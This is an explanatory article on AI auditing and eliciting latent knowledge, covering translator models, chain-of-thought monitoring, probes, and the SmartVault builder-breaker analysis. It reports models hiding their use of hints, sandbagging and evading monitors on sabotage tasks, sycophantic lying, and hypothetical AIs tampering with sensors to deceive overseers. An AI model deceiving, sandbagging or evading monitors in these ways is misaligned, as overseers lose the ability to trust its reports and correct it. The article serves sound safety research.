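# Using AI to audit and translate the intentions of more capable systems

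## An AI that explains what another AI is trying to do

Developers of advanced AI systems can measure what their systems do, but they cannot read a system's aims directly from its internals. One proposal in AI safety research is to have another AI, the *translator*, describe in ordinary language what happens inside the *target system*. A person or a third AI then uses that description to judge whether the target is safe to deploy. Researchers have worked on versions of this idea since at least 2017, at first to make image classifiers and self-driving cars easier to work with, and more recently to find out whether a language model has aims it does not disclose.

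### What training leaves unspecified

A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. In a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, a program first splits the user's text into tokens (short chunks) and turns each token into numbers. Successive layers of artificial neurons combine those numbers until the last layer produces the next token of the reply, and the process repeats. The strengths of the connections between neurons are the network's *weights*. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes between an input and its output, and they differ with every prompt.

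Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the network predict the next token in an enormous body of human writing and adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the right token more likely. This is a form of *imitation training*, in which the network learns to produce the text that people would produce. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training algorithm strengthens the connections behind the successful ones. David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, says in Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that billions of such repetitions produce a network that performs well, but that how it does so internally is a mystery.

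Nobody writes down a goal at any point in this procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The score depends only on the result of an attempt, not on the model's reasons. One model might fix bugs because it aims to produce working code, and another because it aims to get a high score. As long as working code scores highly, both produce the same output and earn the same reward. The difference appears only when the two aims call for different actions, which may not happen until after release.

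A model's weights don't show what it is trying to do either. A modern model has trillions of them, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers looked for a separate neuron for each concept, such as one that always fired for cats, and found none. Each concept involves many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary, where each entry, or feature, ideally stands for one concept. These dictionaries raised high hopes in 2023, but interpreting their entries takes a specialist, and different teams studying the same model got different sets of features.

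### Asking, reading the reasoning, reading the activations

An investigator can ask a model about its aims, but the answer is another output from a network whose training rewarded answers that people liked. A model with an aim that its developers would train away would serve that aim by denying it, so its answer would match that of a model with no such aim.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this text for intent to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehavior and that the opportunity to monitor it may be fragile.

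There is evidence for both warnings. In April 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether a model that used a hint also mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). These figures may make the reasoning look less honest than it is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model never mentions it, and that for some models more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed on other measures. Exame also describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the older GPT-6 Astra. Surprisingly, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when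 it saw only the log of actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Plausible written excuses may have misled it, but this is a guess, because OpenAI has published neither the number of cases nor an explanation.

Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought is fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that cannot control its written reasoning cannot easily clean it up for a monitor. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the new model controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal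 monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that there was no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent text. It still concluded that the results showed the importance of "developing alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought."

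The trend probably does not stop with one model. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without written steps and how well they control the steps they do write, as stand-ins for monitorability. Better pretraining improved reasoning without written steps, and reinforcement learning could improve control over written ones. The OpenAI team expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale, though it calls both measures imperfect. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports from its pre-release testing that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Several safety experts also told Fortune (2026) that they feared Astra's architecture, which runs data through the same layers repeatedly, would set a precedent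 that leads to models whose reasoning steps no human can read.

That leaves the activations, which the network has to compute whether or not it writes anything about them, and which a developer can record in full. Bau says neuroscientists may need five years to study a handful of neurons, while looking at billions of signals in an artificial network takes minutes. But so many unlabeled numbers are hard to interpret. Bau reduces the task to finding out what information the activations contain and what the network uses it for. Translators are attempts to describe this in words. One example is the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another is the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a pair of models that turns an activation into text and rebuilds the activation from that text.

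### From the interpreter network to the interpretability agent

An early and direct statement of the idea dates from 2017. Kate Saenko of Boston University, Trevor Darrell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeynep Akata of the University of Amsterdam wanted to add a second network that could access the first network's inner workings and input and would learn to describe them in text. The World Economic Forum's *Why we might need an 'interpreter', to build our trust in AI* describes the project, which the US defense research agency DARPA funded. The researchers preferred a separate interpreter because making a network explain itself would probably make it slower and less efficient. Saenko gave the example of a car that stops on a badly kept road and tells its passenger that it can't distinguish a pothole from a shadow. She was worried about unintended mistakes and about users losing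 faith in a tool that makes them.

Been Kim of Google Brain called her method TCAV a "translator for humans". She said in Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* that people are easy to fool into trusting something, so interpretability should show when a system is unsafe to use. With TCAV, a doctor could collect about twenty images of a feature that matters in cancer diagnosis and get a score for how much that feature raised a classifier's prediction of cancer. The doctor had to specify the feature, so the method works less well for an investigator who does not know what to look for.

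Language models made free-form descriptions of neurons possible. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older OpenAI model. For each neuron, GPT-4 was given passages of text with the neuron's activations on them, and wrote a short explanation of what made the neuron fire. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each piece of text. Each explanation was scored by how well the predicted activations matched the real ones, so it could be tested without a human judge.

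Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons, but just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or better, the level at which an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest responses. OpenAI also reported that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did, and that the technique worked poorly on larger models. Scores did rise when more capable models wrote the explanations. More fundamentally, a high score showed only a correlation. A neuron that fires on periods might signal that a capital letter comes next or might count sentences, and the method could not distinguish the two because it did not examine what the neuron's activity caused.

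In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT (2023) let the explaining model run experiments. Their "automated interpretability agent" chose its own inputs, observed the outputs and revised its hypothesis. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, gives the example of an artificial neuron that responds to ground transportation. An agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", notice the high value for "car", then test planes and boats before settling on a description. Because nobody has the correct description of a real network to grade against, *FIND* tests agents on more than 2,000 small functions whose workings are known, some of them imitations of neurons. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It typically caught the general rule but missed the region where the function behaved irregularly, which is a problem for a tool meant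 to find rare misbehavior.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor for image models that could also generate and edit pictures, for instance adding antelope horns to a horse to see whether a neuron reacted. Its descriptions of neurons often matched those of human experts, but a person still had to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on a few samples. GPT-4 and its contemporaries produced the explanations in these results, so the failure rates don't show how well a 2026 model would do.

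These systems described neurons, functions and classifiers, mostly from their inputs and outputs, but none translated an intention. *Neurons to Words* (Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger, 2025), a proof of concept, translated activations directly into language. The researchers used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They took the 1,568 numbers that its first layer computes for an image, replaced each with one of five letters according to its strength, and trained a language model on the resulting strings paired with correct descriptions, such as "3 shapes: 1 corner, 1 horizontal, 1 diagonal". The descriptions drew on seven shapes, which the researchers had chosen after inspecting the layer by hand. A translator trained this way learns no word for anything outside that list. This hardly matters for pen strokes, but would be a serious limitation if the translator had to describe a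 goal that nobody had anticipated.

### Translating and auditing

Translating means putting a model's internal state into words. Auditing, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines it, means investigating a model to determine whether it is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from the ones its developers intended. The *auditor*, a person or an AI agent, may use a translator among other tools. Either job can go wrong when the other goes well. An auditor may miss a problem by reading accurate translations of the wrong moments, or reach a correct verdict from translations with some false details. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in pre-release audits of two Claude models. It reads the autoencoders' explanations for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by independent methods.

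An audit that relies on a translator has three steps, each of which can go wrong in its own way. The translator turns an internal state into text, the auditor uses the text to make a claim about the model's goal, and someone makes a decision based on that claim. Suppose a coding model is about to edit a failing test. The auditor records its activations at that moment, and the translator produces "looking for a change the reviewer will not notice". The auditor concludes that the model aims to deceive its reviewers, and the developer holds back the release.

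A translator may guess what the target model is trying to do instead of reading it from the model's internal state. It might infer a plausible intention from the visible situation, or add a specific detail with no basis in the target or its input, which is a *confabulation*. Training can cause this problem. If people reward the answers that look right to them, they may get a *human simulator*, which answers what a human would believe after seeing the same evidence. One proposed alternative is Yoshua Bengio's *Scientist AI*, which would learn to estimate which statements are true and receive no reward for the effects of its answers. Even an honest translator may lack the words to describe a system whose concepts don't match human ones, a problem called *ontology mismatch*. OpenAI's researchers noted in 2023, for example, that a neuron could represent a concept that humans neither understand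 nor have a name for.

Inferring a goal from the text depends on what it takes for a system to have a goal. In The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, Chalmers distinguishes between which concepts are active in a system and the system's attitude to them. The concept "war" may be active in a system that believes a war is happening, or in one that is pursuing a war. In the coding example, the words about an unnoticed change could reflect a plan, a possibility that the model represented and then rejected, or a description of what a careless programmer would do. An accurate translation of a single activation may not distinguish between these readings, and some of them involve no intention on the model's part.

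Finally, the developer has to decide how to act on the report, which requires knowing how often the tools raise false alarms if the report is alarming, or how often they catch bad aims if it is clean. Researchers can measure the detection rate directly only on models in which they have planted the flaw themselves. Those results may not carry over to a target more capable than its overseers. Such a target may recognize the audit as a test, and its overseers may be unable to check its reasoning even when the translation is right.

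## Why training on human answers can teach the wrong thing

The obvious way to build a translator is to train it on people's answers to questions about the target system. These answers cover only the questions people can work out themselves, and a translator is most useful on the questions they can't. The central argument against this imitation training is that the translator may learn to predict what people would say instead of reporting what the target has inferred, and its performance in training may look the same either way.

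### Honest answers and predicted answers

Ordinary language models already show a mild form of the problem. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post, imagines asking two models what happens if you break a mirror. The weaker model answers that the mirror is broken, and the more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The advanced model might well call this a superstition if asked directly, but it was trained to continue text the way people do. People often say false things, so the most likely continuation is not always the most truthful, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out.

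A developer might try to fix this by training on answers that people have checked. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined this "naive training strategy" in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. The developer trains one AI to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. The training uses only questions that people can answer reliably. Christiano wanted the AI to share whatever knowledge it uses to do the job. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger, and if it expects the merger because executives have been in talks for a month, it should mention that too.

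At least two policies would do well in this training. An AI with the *intended policy* translates its own understanding of the world into language and answers as honestly as it can. An AI with the *instrumental policy* gives whatever answer will score well, which in the simplest case is the answer a person would give. The two policies give the same answers wherever people know the truth, but differ on questions people could not have answered on their own.

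### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through the problem in detail for an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate well, so an AI operates it. The AI relies on a *predictor*, a model that takes in the video so far from a security camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

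This search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. The predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal, so people approve of it and the AI carries out the plan. But the predictor probably had to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict that video, because the tampering is why the camera shows a diamond. This information about the tampering is *latent knowledge*, which means the predictor uses it but does not include it in its output.

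To extract this knowledge, the developer adds a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The questions are about physical facts rather than the AI's aims, which are harder to define. In the training scenes, a much weaker AI operates the vault. Its attempts at tampering are obvious, so people can label the scenes with confidence.

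To work out how the reporter might compute its answers, Christiano and his co-authors assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a *Bayes net*. This is a diagram where each node is a variable, such as whether a robber is in the room, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The net also specifies how probable each value of a node is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Once some values are known, the rules of probability give the likely values of the rest, a calculation called inference.

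The predictor's net and the human net have different nodes. A person might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, each recording what is at that point, and no node for the diamond.

The *direct translator* starts from what the predictor has inferred. For each node in the human net, it has a function that calculates the node's value from the predictor's nodes. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the human net's possible locations covers that point. If the diamond is in a robber's pack, the direct translator answers that it is there, whatever the video shows.

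The *human simulator* takes from the predictor only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part. It then infers what a person would infer after seeing them. If nothing in the video would make a person suspicious, it answers that the diamond is safe.

Let *z* be everything the predictor has inferred, and let *v* be the video and actions alone. The direct translator's answer is *g*(*z*), where *g* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The human simulator's answer is *h*(*v*), where *h* is the inference a person would make. On the training scenes, *g*(*z*) = *h*(*v*) because people can tell from the video what happened. The two answers differ when a plan fools the people watching.

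Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets, but they argue that a training method good enough for messy networks should also work on a tidy one. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find a single plausible way it could fail. Their argument therefore identifies a way for training to fail but does not estimate how often it would.

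### An example in numbers

Suppose people label 1,000 scenes in which a careful viewer can tell whether the diamond is safe. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. If every label is right, the direct translator and the human simulator both match all 1,000 and have the same loss, so the labels do not favor either.

Now suppose people mislabel 10 of the scenes because they mistake a certain reflection for the diamond. The human simulator makes the same mistake, so it still matches all 1,000 labels. The direct translator answers every scene correctly and matches only 990. Training counts its correct answers on the 10 mislabeled scenes as errors, which pushes the reporter toward the human simulator.

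After training, the developer uses the reporter on 100 scenes where the AI has tampered with the camera in a way no person could detect. If the predictor represented the tampering each time, the direct translator reports all 100 cases and the human simulator reports none.

| Invented test | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched in 1,000 checkable scenes, all labels right | 1,000 | 1,000 |
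| Labels matched in the same scenes, 10 labels wrong | 990 | 1,000 |
| Tampering reported in 100 scenes where people cannot detect it | 100 | 0 |

The ten mistakes give the simulator an advantage only because they follow a pattern. If people had known the right answers but pressed the wrong button at random, the simulator could not have predicted those mistakes, and both reporters would have matched 990 of the human answers.

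Even a very low error rate could matter in a large training set. Christiano and his co-authors consider collecting a billion labels without a single error, which would require an error rate of about one in a billion. But they think labeling errors are the more tractable part of the problem. If training favored the honest reporter when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with a small number of mistakes. They worry more about the case where every label is correct but the labels don't determine whether training produces the honest reporter.

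### How well the premises hold up

The argument assumes that people cannot label the hard cases, but this depends partly on their tools. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. A developer could likewise install more cameras in the vault. Christiano and his co-authors think this is worth doing, but they expect that it may fail against an AI capable of sufficiently complex plans. They also dislike adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

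More data does not help if people cannot interpret it. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its laser measurements to a person, who can see all the data points but can't tell what objects they describe. People have the same difficulty with a model's activations, so the premise probably holds for a translator that works from them.

The argument also assumes that both reporters fit the labels. Friedl and colleagues support this with a proof. They define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable given what it observes, and an *evaluation simulator* as an AI that gives the answer the evaluator (a person or an automated system) considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but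 would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

They give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model could learn to predict whether the code works or what the engineer would say about it. Both would score perfectly in training, and they would differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

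The paper's title overstates its result. The proof shows that training cannot guarantee honesty if it depends only on behavior and favors none of the AIs that perform equally well. It does not show that dishonesty is likely, and real training does favor some solutions, because it finds them much more easily than others. The proof also does not cover cases where the AI's concepts differ from human ones.

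The result about mistakes likewise assumes an AI that performs perfectly by the evaluator's standard, but real models do not always copy their teachers' errors. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some but not all of its mistakes. They expect a mistake to persist when a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, would greatly reduce the loss. This suggests that a few odd mistakes may do less harm than the invented example implies, while a consistent human bias could do more.

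There is good reason to expect training to produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator only has to look up the result and express it in human terms, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from beginning to end. Neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first, so translation may be easier to learn. Christiano wrote in 2021 that a large share of the optimists he had talked to in machine learning expected sufficiently capable models to generalize honestly, and ARC's report calls the idea plausible at first sight.

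One reply is that an AI whose job involves people already has to predict them. It could reuse that ability to answer questions, whereas honest translation might require a new ability. Even an honest reporter needs some ability to predict people if it is trained by imitation. A commenter on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* noted that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that matching the human wording takes a good understanding of how people think. Christiano agreed that this was a problem and suggested penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another.

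ARC's main reply does not depend on reuse. The complexity of simulating a person depends on how complicated human reasoning is, which doesn't change as the predictor grows. Translating becomes more complex the more the predictor's variables differ from human ones. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the function that computes the number of people in a room from those variables could be very long.

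ARC makes this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and think in terms of moving objects. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its description grows in proportion to the object's size. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and the description of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator.

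Neither side can settle by argument whether translation is simpler, because that depends on how a particular network represents the world. ARC concedes that its example of a predictor built on low-level physics is not very realistic. Still, the argument does show that good performance on questions people can check is weak evidence of honesty on questions they can't.

### From easy questions to hard ones

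Researchers can test this only on questions whose answers they know. They usually train on easy questions, withhold the answers to harder ones, and check whether honest answering carries over. Many of these experiments use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A probe is a very limited reporter because it outputs only a score.

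*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports an early set of experiments on models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. The researchers made 96 of these "quirky" models by training eight language models on each of 12 datasets. They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", where the model's own answers were unreliable.

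The results supported the optimists. The team scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

But the training left the same ambiguity as in the SmartVault, because in Alice's prompts the correct answer was also the answer the model was about to give. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output and so repeated Bob's mistakes. The models were small, with at most 12 billion weights, and the researchers had planted both the knowledge and the errors.

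Newer experiments show where this kind of transfer works well and where it is weaker. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", although they did better with "and". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found strong transfer among simple factual tasks but weak transfer to harder ones, across all five prompt styles tested. Probes trained directly on one of the harder tasks were almost perfect, so the model's activations contained information that the probes trained on easy tasks missed.

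Some of the failures involve what people believe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than the quirky ones. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but they missed sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and which is the failure most like a human simulator's. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so a common signal exists. But finding it took labeled examples of the lies, and nobody could supply those for tampering that people cannot detect.

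In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the truth compete with other features. They gave a model one right and one wrong solution to a school math problem, with a prompt indicating that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another test, on politicians' claims, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. No method worked reliably, whether it trained on easy questions or used no labels, and combining methods only partly helped. The researchers chose distractions they expected to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often such failures would occur in normal use.

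Other researchers have trained models to answer more honestly instead of adding a probe, because models don't always say what they know. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that further training on example answers often leads models to make things up when a question goes beyond their knowledge. Probes could still identify those questions from the activations, even when the probes were trained before the extra training, which suggests that the models had kept the information but stopped reporting it.

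Training a model to report honestly in easy cases can also make it more honest in harder ones. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to admit simple mistakes, which also made them more willing to admit hidden objectives. This is encouraging for auditing, but the researchers had put the objectives in the prompt, along with instructions to conceal them, and they caution that the result might differ for objectives acquired through training.

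A higher honesty score may not mean that a model has become more honest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes attempts to make Chinese Qwen models disclose what they withhold. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat examples, raised their honesty scores, but a DeepSeek version of the same data made little difference. The researchers suggest that the original data may have moved the models toward non-Chinese values. If so, the models had partly learned to repeat a different group's views, which the test counted as honesty.

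The arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues comes closest to training on flawed human labels. A small Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one, so agreeing with a mistaken user was often rewarded at least as much as correcting them. The model wrongly agreed in about 47% of tests before training and 48% afterwards, so the rewards neither created the habit nor removed it.

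In another version, each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the test prompts described a strict evaluator. The rate of wrong agreement fell to about 22%, averaged over nine training runs that differed only in their random seed. In six runs, the model learned to adjust its answers to the evaluator described in the prompt, but in the other three it remained sycophantic.

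## Attempts to make the honest reporter win in training

If the human simulator fits the correct labels as well as the direct translator does, a developer can either collect data on which the two reporters disagree or change the training so that it favors the honest reporter even when both fit the data. Researchers proposed many versions of both approaches in 2021 and 2022, but for nearly every proposal, someone found a case in which it would fail.

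### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test proposals on paper, in a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor reasons. The builder then describes what an honest reporter would do there, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may object that the situation makes no sense, or that training would find the honest reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

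To win, the breaker must describe a situation in which the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a concrete question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, even though the predictor clearly has the right information. The situation only has to be possible, not likely. The team chose this severe standard because a method that works for human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. A solution must also add only a little to the computation needed to train the AI without it, because otherwise developers would have a reason to skip it.

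### Better labels

One remedy is to take the labels from someone who knows more than an observer watching the video. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with anything. A reporter that copies the observer gets the label wrong.

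The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer. This reporter checks for all 100 vulnerabilities, so its answers match the operator's labels. It fails only when the AI uses an attack that no person could have thought of, such as corrupting the camera's memory through a physical effect in its transistors that people do not understand.

The builder can then give people AI assistants that teach them what they are missing. Proposals for doing this include debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into parts small enough for people to check. Christiano and his co-authors assume that these methods work and still find a counterexample. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, may acquire some knowledge with less computation than any process that also has to explain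 it. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might take far more computation to train. If computation is limited, the predictor could then learn things that the assistants cannot teach, and the reporter could simulate the best-informed person that the assistants could produce within that limit.

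A more speculative remedy, *imitative generalization*, searches for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions, and has them adopt it directly, without the teaching. But the best model for prediction may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could predict the video and still be unable to label the scene.

Developers could reduce labeling mistakes by having an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong, and by rechecking or discarding the few examples that push the reporter most strongly toward simulating people. These checks only protect an advantage that the honest reporter already has.

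### Penalties on how the reporter computes

Training can also take into account how a reporter arrives at its answers. The developer adds a penalty, called a *regularizer*, to the usual loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty. So the builder looks for a feature of the computation that gives the human simulator a larger penalty than the honest reporter.

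A penalty on complexity works against the direct translator when it is the more complex reporter, as in the Game of Life example. Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, would make the translator simpler, but it could still be the more complex reporter if the predictor is large enough.

Penalizing computation time looks more promising, because the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But the lookup may be slow if the predictor has ten trillion variables, and simulating a person may be quick if the training scenes are easy to interpret. The builder could add scenes that are harder to interpret, but they would have to be hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. An encrypted message wouldn't work, for example, because neither could decode it. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than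 the earlier ones and leave open whether a clever dataset could keep the direct translator faster.

Another penalty targets the human simulator's reliance on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The developer penalizes the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads, plus its own. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed the rip, because the rip determines what a person would believe.

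The breaker reverses the order of events. A robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is not yet settled. A reporter that stops as soon as it has determined either what is true or what people will believe can finish sooner than an honest one, so the penalty favors this shortcut if it ever helps in training.

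A person can also compare answers across many scenes. In one of the report's examples, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. Some plans have a harmless-looking property, such as repeatedly reading the same place in memory. The predictor computes that 49% of these plans lead to tampering, while people would still guess 1%. The predicted video therefore shows a diamond in about half of them. Each time it does, the human simulator rates tampering and a successful defense as equally likely, since people give each a 1% chance. Over all these plans, it reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost never both, whereas two unrelated events with those chances would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, with no such pattern.

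A penalty for suspicious patterns would therefore hurt the human simulator, unless the reporter learned to adjust its answers to hide them. To do that, it would have to identify where people's predictions go wrong. A model only twice the size of the human one might be enough for this, and running it would take very little compute compared with translating a predictor a trillion times larger. The report calls this argument "very far from watertight".

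### Reporters that help compress the predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether the diamond is present by checking whether the predictor's 38th variable equals its 187th, which would give nonsense with a predictor that used those variables differently. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it gives plausible answers with many predictors. Training could therefore penalize a reporter for the number of predictors it works with.

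The same idea can be used to reward a reporter for helping to compress the predictor. A description's length in bits is the number of yes-or-no choices it settles. If a predictor takes 1,000 bits to specify, but only 16 possible predictors give plausible answers through a certain reporter, anyone who has the reporter needs just 4 more bits to pick out the right one, which saves 996 bits. A direct translator may be long, but these savings could offset much of its length, and the predictor and translator together might then be shorter than the predictor and human simulator together.

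The breaker's reporter stores a copy of the predictor. Before each answer, it spot-checks the attached predictor against the copy. If it finds a difference, it answers with nonsense. Otherwise it simulates a person. It works with exactly one predictor, so it earns the full reward. The copy adds little to the reporter's length if the predictor is short to describe. For example, a physics simulation can apply a few laws to an enormous number of atoms.

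Christiano and colleagues suggest compressing the reporter as well. The reporter would start with a few facts (diamonds are hard, sparkly and rare, and occur in the earth's mantle) instead of a complete definition of a diamond in the predictor's terms. Training would then look for something in the predictor that fits everything else people know about diamonds. This works only if the starting description excludes the human simulator, and the team did not know whether such a description exists.

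### Christiano's three steps

The compression idea goes back to a proposal Christiano made earlier in 2021. The proposal addresses the worry that an AI could answer questions by reusing its existing model of people. In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes *N* bits, looking up the human answer takes 1,000 more, and honest translation takes 10,000 more. A preference for short descriptions therefore favors the human answer by 9,000 bits.

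His first step is to make honest answering offset its own complexity. The AI gets two output components, one that answers honestly and one that predicts the human answer. Training first specifies both components and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. Training then fills in the other half, requiring the two components to agree on the training questions.

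The condition saves bits because it rules out nearly every way of filling in the people. If they used language at random, their answers would almost never match the honest ones. Christiano assumes that only one in 2^10,000 of the possible completions has people who use language correctly, which saves 10,000 bits:

(*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000

This equals the cost of the AI that only predicts human answers. At best, then, the first step removes a disadvantage.

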